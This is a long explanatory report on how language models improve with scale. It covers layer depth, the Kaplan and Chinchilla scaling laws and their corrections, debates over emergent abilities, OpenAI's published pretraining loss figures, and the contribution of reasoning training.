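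The rough conclusion of these studies, that the best depth grows slowly, probably holds for frontier models, but their exact numbers probably don't. GPT-3 is 25 times larger than the biggest model Fahim and Karim trained. The best ratio of width to depth depends on the fitted coefficients, and Liu and Gore expect these coefficients to change with the architecture and the data.

### Reasoning tasks that need depth

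Loss on ordinary text could fail to show much of the benefit of depth, because few tokens depend on several steps of reasoning. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch only on artificial maths problems. One might say that each film studio has five times as many backpacks as another room, whose number depends on a third room, and so on, with the sentences in random order. The models wrote out their solutions step by step.

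Depth made a large difference. A model with 4 layers and a width of 1,920 averaged 68.6% over the tests, while one with 16 layers and a width of 640 averaged 92.5% with half the parameters. Most of the gain came by 8 layers, which reached 90.3% at the smaller size, compared with 94.0% for 20 layers.

Depth helps even a model that can write down its steps, and it matters most for reasoning that people don't usually write down. Before writing anything, the model has to work out which quantities the question depends on, and the solutions in the training data left that planning out. Ye and colleagues read the model's internal states and found that early layers could identify quantities one or two links from the question, while later layers could identify more distant ones. They say the model would no longer need the extra depth if the training data also spelled out the planning.

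### Repairing the late layers

Late layers may also have weak effects because of how most language models handle the residual stream, a running total that grows as each layer adds its output. Each layer takes a rescaled copy of the total as input but adds its output to the full-sized total, so a late layer changes it very little. Sun and colleagues named this the "curse of depth" in 2025. Their fix, LayerNorm Scaling, slows the growth by dividing each layer's input by the square root of the layer's number.

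Results with LayerNorm Scaling are mixed. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no discernible improvement in how much the later layers contributed when using it, but found that they contributed more in models that start shallow and gain layers during training. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, found that it improved average benchmark scores in a 1.3-billion-parameter model but made very deep, narrow models worse beyond 96 layers.

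The same paper gives the clearest evidence that the limit on depth can be raised. Srivastava and Kanan trained narrow models with between 48 and 512 layers. The standard design stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. Their own method adjusts how strongly each layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, based on the layer's position. With this method, the loss kept falling almost all the way to 512 layers. Trying a range of learning rates for every method didn't change this.

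In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) returned to an older design that rescales the stream itself after every addition. Deep versions were hard to train because, by their estimate, the signal that adjusts the parameters halves with every two steps down the stack. They prevent this by giving the incoming stream much more weight in each sum. Their networks beat the standard design at every depth tested and trained stably at more than 1,000 layers. They count attention and feed-forward steps as separate layers, so their deepest network has about 512 layers in the usual sense.

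Kevin Wang and colleagues had success with networks of about 1,000 layers in reinforcement learning in 2025, but those weren't transformers and didn't model language. The deepest of Srivastava and Kanan's language models had only 111 million parameters. These results make it unlikely that transformers have a fixed critical depth. It is still unclear whether hundreds of layers are worth using in a large model.

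### Layer counts of published models

If more layers had driven progress since GPT-3, later models should have many more layers. The layer counts below come from papers by Fahim and Karim, Hu and colleagues, and Gahtan and colleagues.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 96 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 118 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 80 |
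| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2024 | 32 billion | 64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | 12 billion | 48 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2026 | 27 billion | 64 |

Qwen3.5 27B is far more capable than GPT-3, though it has only two thirds as many layers and less than a sixth as many parameters, so more layers can't explain the improvement. Even within a model family, developers often add parameters without adding layers. Qwen 2.5 has 28 layers at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 has 32 at both 4 and 9 billion.

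Most of the models in the table are mid-sized and open. The makers of the leading closed models don't publish layer counts, so GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2 could be much deeper than anything listed. Under Liu and Gore's rule, a thousandfold increase in training compute would take a model from GPT-3's 96 layers to about 300, while its number of parameters would grow more than thirtyfold.

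## What scaling laws predict, and what they leave unpredicted

A lab with a thousand times more compute must decide how to divide it between a larger model and more text, because training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Full-size runs cost too much for trial and error, so researchers train many small models, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to plan the large run. This formula, called a scaling law, also predicts the large run's loss before anyone pays for the run, which is why it interests forecasters of AI progress.

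### Fitting the curve

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured each one's loss on text it hadn't seen. When they plotted loss against the number of parameters, with both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on such axes is a power law. For models with plenty of data, it was

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / parameters)^0.076

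so each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. They found similar lines for data (exponent 0.095) and compute (0.050), and none of them showed any sign of bending.

Each point on such a plot should show the lowest loss a model of that size can reach. A badly chosen learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, puts the point too high. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning such settings matters. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations a law appeared, and with 256 it predicted the larger model's loss accurately. Larger models were much less sensitive to their settings, but Lourie and colleagues warn that small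 errors compound when extrapolating the loss itself.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that differences in the formula, the training setup or the fitting method can significantly change the conclusions. The most famous disagreement in the field arose from such differences.

### Parameters against data

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a lab should use most of its extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about 5.5 times as large but would need only 1.8 times as much text. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

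Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate how best to split compute between model size and training text. In one method, they trained models of many sizes on each of nine compute budgets and plotted the final loss against model size. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a small model can't make full use of the text and a large one uses up the budget before it has seen enough. This best size grew as compute to the power 0.49. The other methods gave 0.50 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. On these estimates, parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute.

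To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla did better on almost every test, scoring 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla is half as wide and so has a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla used about 200 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets, so this was a real extrapolation, although they had only these two large runs to check it with.

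In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) worked out why the two groups disagreed by reproducing the older result and then correcting its setup one step at a time. The exponent in the table measures how fast the best model size grows with compute.

| Setup, each row building on the one above | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method, reproduced | 0.84 |
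| Counting the compute of the final matrix | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning settings for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues' own exponent was 0.88 before they adjusted for batch size, the amount of text per update. The final matrix scores the possible next tokens, and leaving it out underestimates the compute by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. Warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models on small budgets had barely got through it. They seemed to need more text than they did, which made the need for text appear to grow slowly with compute. The decay of the learning rate, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, turned out to matter little.

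Kaplan and colleagues correctly found that loss falls smoothly with scale, but they misjudged how to divide compute between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. GPT-3 could therefore match the predicted loss and still fall well short of the best model trainable with the same compute. A scaling law describes the results of a particular way of training, so a better way can beat its predictions.

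Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. A company that will run a model billions of times may prefer a smaller one trained on far more text, since a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method was to fit one formula to all their final losses:

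L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third from limited training data. The formula for width and depth in the previous section splits the second term in two. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰ and D is 1.4 × 10¹². N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94.

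Suppose a lab makes both numbers ten times larger, which takes a hundred times the compute. The size term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.19, to 0.038, and the data term by 10^0.28, or 1.91, to 0.086. The predicted loss is then about 1.81. Perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, falls from 6.9 to 6.1.

These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula, getting a floor of 1.82, with A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Its fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, because it averaged the errors over the data points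 instead of summing them. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this. Their original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with their other two methods, and the corrected fit implies about 20.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
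| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two columns describe the same experiments, and their predictions nearly agree for the models that existed in 2022 but diverge as models grow. Under the published constants, a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training text, if that much text is available, would reach a loss of 1.81. That is slightly below the lowest loss possible under the corrected constants, though this corrected floor is itself uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03.

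A better formula may improve forecasts. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one in which the size and data terms interact, as they did in Kaplan and colleagues' version. On one large set of runs, the new formula roughly halved the error inside the fitted range, from 0.77 to 0.41. Far outside that range, both formulas had much larger and nearly equal errors, at 2.32 and 2.46. When both were fitted to a restricted part of the same runs, the new formula was about six times more accurate far from the data. Because a close fit to the available runs doesn't guarantee a good forecast, forecasters should want to see a formula tested on runs much larger than the ones used to fit it.

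### The floor and the last small reductions

E is an estimate of the lowest achievable loss, which the formula predicts for a model with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. Its value depends on both the text and how a program splits it into tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues' power laws predict that loss keeps falling toward zero, though they noted that it must level off somewhere. They also noticed that, far beyond the models they had trained, their compute trend predicted a lower loss than their data trend allowed. The two trends crossed at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, and they guessed that the loss at this point might be the entropy of text. They thought the position of the crossing could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.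 The loss of 1.7 is close to Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of 1.69, but probably by luck, because the two groups used different text and split it into tokens differently.

If there is a floor, the distance to it is a better measure of progress than the percentage by which the total loss falls. Going from 1.94 to 1.81 is a drop of only 6%, but it removes half of the loss that could ever be removed. Kaplan and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a string of random characters added to every text, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model less able. They suggest that even a small decrease in the distance to the floor could mean a large gain in quality.

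Branwen's pronoun example showed how little a new skill can lower the average loss, and a rarer skill can lower it even less. Suppose that one token in a thousand can be predicted only by following a proof, and that a new model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 where the old one gave it 0.1. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022. The hundredfold increase in compute considered above lowers the average loss by more than fifty times as much, so a model could learn to follow proofs without visibly changing the loss curve. That larger drop could also come entirely from remembering more obscure names and dates, since the formula predicts only how much the average loss will fall, not which tokens the model will get better at predicting.

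### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which larger models had a skill that smaller ones lacked. It called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero on three-digit addition, and the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some methods also began to work only at a certain size. Asking a model to write out a chain of thought helped with mathematical word problems only from roughly 100 billion parameters.

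Results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show why explanations of a model's failure call for caution. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training task, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance without changing either the architecture or the training task in this way.

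*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of the jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Many tests give credit only if every part of an answer is right. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Success per step | Average steps right | Whole task right |
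|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 6.5 of 10 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 8 of 10 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 of 10 | 60% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next. The middle column rises evenly, but the last column stays near zero for two rows and then rises sharply. On a 100-question test, the first two rows would be hard to tell apart.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models. When they counted how many digits of an arithmetic answer were wrong, instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, the sudden jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also produced apparent emergent abilities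 in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was improving while accuracy was still flat. But they said that this improvement doesn't let anyone predict the scale at which accuracy will start to rise sharply.

### What the scoring objection leaves open

There is now good evidence that some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models through training on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. The models' scores began to rise only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The same happened when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability a model assigned to the right answer, which can change gradually.

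Chance also affects what a model learns. The random seed sets a model's parameters at the start of training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models of the same design that learned addition from different seeds split into two groups, one that could handle longer numbers and one that couldn't. The split remained when performance was measured with a continuous score.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the network for the cause of sudden gains in capability. They used Pythia, a family of open models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, which requires the model to find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what came after it. The probability of the right answer was tiny for most of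 training, then rose sharply within a short interval, at a different point for each seed. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

The jump came when several attention heads learned which parts of the input to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it, and this recovered most of the missing ability. If a large model learns thousands of such skills at different times, its average loss can fall smoothly even though it learns each skill abruptly. The models and tasks in this study were very small, so it is uncertain how far the explanation extends to skills such as writing software.

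Who is right about emergence may not matter much for a forecast. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people usually care about the all-or-nothing result, such as whether a program works, rather than whether 95% of its lines are correct. The paper adds that researchers tend to find a smoothly improving score only after they have seen the jump in performance, so the choice of score may reflect hindsight.

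Even if forecasters knew the right smooth score in advance, they could still be very unsure how often a model would complete a long task. Suppose a forecaster expects next year's model to get 95% of steps right, give or take three points. If steps succeed or fail independently, that implies a success rate of 43% to 82% on the ten-step task and about 0.02% to 13% on a hundred-step task. Forecasting longer tasks therefore requires a more precise estimate of the success rate per step. Real steps aren't independent, and a model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than these figures.

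### From loss to task scores

Several groups have tried to predict task scores in two stages, first from compute to loss and then from loss to the score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often the second stage works, using 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good results. Only 18 of them (39%) improved in the smooth way the formula assumes. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend.

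Small choices in a study's setup can reverse its result. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on a separate body of text. For one question-answering test, the training text that looked better depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or on computer code. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down with scale in one study and improved steadily in another. Some results only look disorderly, though. In one case there seemed to be no trend because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

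Loss tracks ability much more closely when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. Differences in data may be part of why Gopher did so much better than GPT-3. The published Chinchilla constants give a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 2.00 for GPT-3, but Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU and GPT-3 only 43.9%. The constants come from DeepMind's text, and GPT-3 was trained on different text, so the formula isn't a reliable way to compare the two.

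Post-training weakens the link further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can raise task scores substantially without a change in pretraining compute. A forecast based only on the base model's loss omits these gains.

Newer methods drop the simple formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that extends a model's record of scores, using the model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families it hadn't seen. This is an improvement for labs that want to predict how a test score will develop, but the method needs earlier scores to work from, and an average error of two points could still include a few large misses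 on tasks where scores jump.

Another approach is the "broken" neural scaling law, which Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023. It joins several power laws with different slopes into one curve, so it can describe scores that stay flat and then climb, or that fall before they rise. Predicting a break, where the slope changes, is much harder than describing one. If all the models trained so far lie on one side of a break, their scores contain little or no information about the slope on the other side, and a single power law will fit them just as well.

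### Using a scaling law in a forecast

Scaling laws are most reliable for predicting the loss of a larger model trained on the same kind of data with the same methods. Chinchilla's design came from such an extrapolation, and it worked. Predictions become less accurate the further they extrapolate, as the two sets of constants show, and they no longer apply once the lab changes its methods, as OpenAI did between the models whose losses it published in November 2026.

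Scaling laws give much weaker guidance on when a particular ability will arrive. A forecaster who has to name a date can at least look beyond the headline score to success on individual steps or the probability a model gives to correct answers, but should still give a wide range. A score near zero is weak evidence that an ability is far off. In the ten-step example, a model that rises from 0.1% to 1.3% seems to have made no progress, but it is already a third of the way from the first row to a 60% success rate. When GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, its developers proposed a new design, but a larger model of the old design was enough.

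## What larger pretraining runs delivered and what came from other methods

OpenAI trained GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 on next-token prediction with much the same architecture, mainly making the training run larger each time. According to Jakub Pachocki's essay on OpenAI's log-perplexities, GPT-2 (2019) was arguably the first model that could reliably write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 (2020) could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4 (2023) could reason usefully in a written chain of thought.

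GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the MMLU exam, nearly twice GPT-3's score. Post-training added little to exam scores like this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average of 73.7% over a set of exams for the base model and 74.0% for the post-trained model. OpenAI had also predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size or number of layers, so outsiders can't tell how it divided the growth between depth, width and data. But in early 2023 there was a good case that larger pretraining runs accounted for most of the progress.

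### Reports of a slowdown

In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collects the evidence. OpenAI's new model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its generation, that year, but then removed the promise from its website.

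SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, disputed this account. It reported that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had improved with scale as expected, and that the company was using it to write training data and grade answers for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so it had little commercial reason to sell a large model if it could pass most of that model's ability on to a smaller one.

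OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It cost developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times as much as GPT-4o, yet in mathematics and programming it did worse than cheaper models that OpenAI had trained to reason. GPT-5 followed in August, and many people were unimpressed. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* listed ideas drafted before the launch and said that not needing to revise them was a sign of "how uneventful GPT-5 is".

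Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while GPT-5 solved 65%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. It had to use different tests for the two steps because GPT-4 had come close to full marks on many of the old ones.

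Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates for software tasks by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) and 3 hours for GPT-5. GPT-5's time horizon was 45 times as long as GPT-4's but only 4.5 times as long as that of o1, which had come out eight months earlier. People who had used reasoning models before GPT-5 had already seen much of the improvement.

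So ability was clearly still growing in 2025. Whether pretraining was still contributing was harder to tell, because the labs kept their losses secret.

### OpenAI's loss record

Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 answer much of that question for one company. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had held out of training. Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that labs agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until their safety methods caught up. The figures omit GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor measure of their general ability.

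Log-perplexity is easier to picture as a probability. e^(−log-perplexity) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the right tokens. For GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99, that is 37%. Confident mistakes lower a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. If a model assigns the right token a probability of 90% in one place and 10% in another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%.

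Microsoft has since measured its MAI Base 2 on OpenAI's scale, using the same code and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). It got 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's announcement in the newsletter thezvi. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed several OpenAI models in a reply to Pachocki. IT之家's Chinese-language article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures, including 0.876 for GPT-4.5.

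| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average (geometric mean) probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| MAI Base 2 (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects the next major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The difference between 40% and 47% compounds over a passage. On a typical stretch of 20 tokens, the model at 0.76 assigns about 20 times as much probability as GPT-4 did to the code programmers actually wrote (e raised to 20 × 0.15). Over 100 tokens, the factor is about three million.

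The timing of the fall in loss is more surprising than its size. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for years. GPT-4o and o1 are both at about 0.904, and o3, released in April 2025, is at 0.902. Mowshowitz notes that even GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, shows little improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Most of the gains in OpenAI's models between early 2023 and late 2025 therefore came from something other than a better base model.

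Pretraining then started to improve quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses. The first falls by 0.022 a year, and the second, which starts in February 2026, falls by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

Pachocki credits research and compute, and to a lesser extent AI's own contributions to the work. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw gives a more specific explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Then, around March 2026, came a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as combining two years of research. By outside estimates, a very large training run takes three to four months, so there was time for at least one more between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw isn't certain of this explanation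 but thinks it should be the default until someone finds evidence against it.

If gw is right, the flat years and the steep months are parts of a single delayed improvement, and neither rate is a good guide to the future. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 in a little over three years, or between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 16 months at that rate, but less than five months at the 2026 rate.

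Journalists seem to have been right in 2024 that OpenAI's large runs were disappointing, but many readers wrongly inferred that pretraining itself had hit a wall. The losses of OpenAI's models fell sharply once it had better methods and larger runs. Throughout 2025, Raschka maintained that pretraining was not plateauing and was merely boring compared with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's record supports his claim that the method still worked, though its own base models had been close to a plateau.

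Microsoft's result shows that a second company could get well below GPT-4.5's loss. Its base model took 38 days to train on 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). The result isn't fully independent confirmation, because Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032.

### Doubts about the measurements

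OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose a file is 1,000 tokens long under the old tokenizer and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have an average loss of 910 / 950, or about 0.96. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, and the chart could hide some real progress in the flat years.

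The tokenizer switch is a poor explanation of the fall in 2026, which came long after it. Only another switch, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens, would produce a spurious fall of that kind. The general solution is to divide the total by the text's length in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, suggests this for comparisons between labs. Taylor and McCoy found that tokenizer differences systematically skew comparisons, so they built a benchmark that adjusts for them.

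The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, but this matters less for the trend than it might seem. Every model is scored on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard file shifts all the losses in roughly the same direction, and the shift mostly cancels when we subtract one loss from another.

A bigger problem is that the test consists of one company's code. A lab that puts more code into its training data could score higher without improving at law or history. This is plausible, since Raschka mentions choosing how much code to include as a typical source of pretraining gains. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the whole curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that but accepts that it's possible.

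*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. The general decline is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of OpenAI's code, but the sudden bend in 2026 could still be one. OpenAI could largely settle that question by publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose.

Even if the numbers are right, lower loss may not have caused the new abilities. The model at 0.76 started solving open mathematics problems, but as Mowshowitz points out, everything about these models improves over time, so almost any two measures will be correlated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. To separate their effects, someone would have to give an old base model the newest post-training and test what it can do. No lab has published such a test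 at this scale.

Broad test scores don't always follow the loss, either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while its losses were falling steeply, but the model only equalled GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61 points, on Artificial Analysis's index of many benchmarks. It was far ahead on security tests, where Willison lists scores of 100% against 78.5% on ExploitBench and 42.4% against 30.3% on ExploitGym. Researchers at Google DeepMind also point out, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, that low perplexity doesn't show that a model is accurate. A model that predicts human text well also has to predict people's mistakes.

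Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki likewise says it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would come at these losses. For losses of 0.68 to 0.70, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" but doesn't know what they will be. This seriously limits forecasters, since a lab may know its next model's loss to two decimal places and still be unable to say whether the model will be able to run a research project. Loss can still help forecasters, because someone who expected each large fall to bring *some* important new ability would have done well so far.

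### Reasoning training

The base models of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, so their differences come almost entirely from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Kaplan compared them using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
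| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a better base model than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. Reasoning training raised o1's score to 15.5 points above GPT-4o's and o3's to 22 points above it, with no real change in loss. According to IT之家, Kaplan argued that if regulators had set a limit on loss alone, GPT-4.5 would have reached it before the more capable o3.

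Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode. The small gain from 3.5 to 3.6 fits SemiAnalysis's account that Anthropic was using a larger, unreleased model to improve Sonnet, though other kinds of post-training could explain it equally well.

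Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on long written solutions to problems whose answers a program can check. GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought, and Pachocki says this led OpenAI to train for it. The gain from reasoning training therefore depended on an ability that pretraining had produced, which is one reason it is hard to give each stage a fixed share of the credit.

The change is also visible in the pace of progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts since 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the capability index of the best available models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both labs got the same one-time increase from large-scale reasoning training, about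 a year apart. Others think that AI coding agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, and the data are too sparse to decide between the two explanations. If nostalgebraist is right, a forecaster who counted the two labs' gains as separate accelerations would expect too much progress over the next few years.

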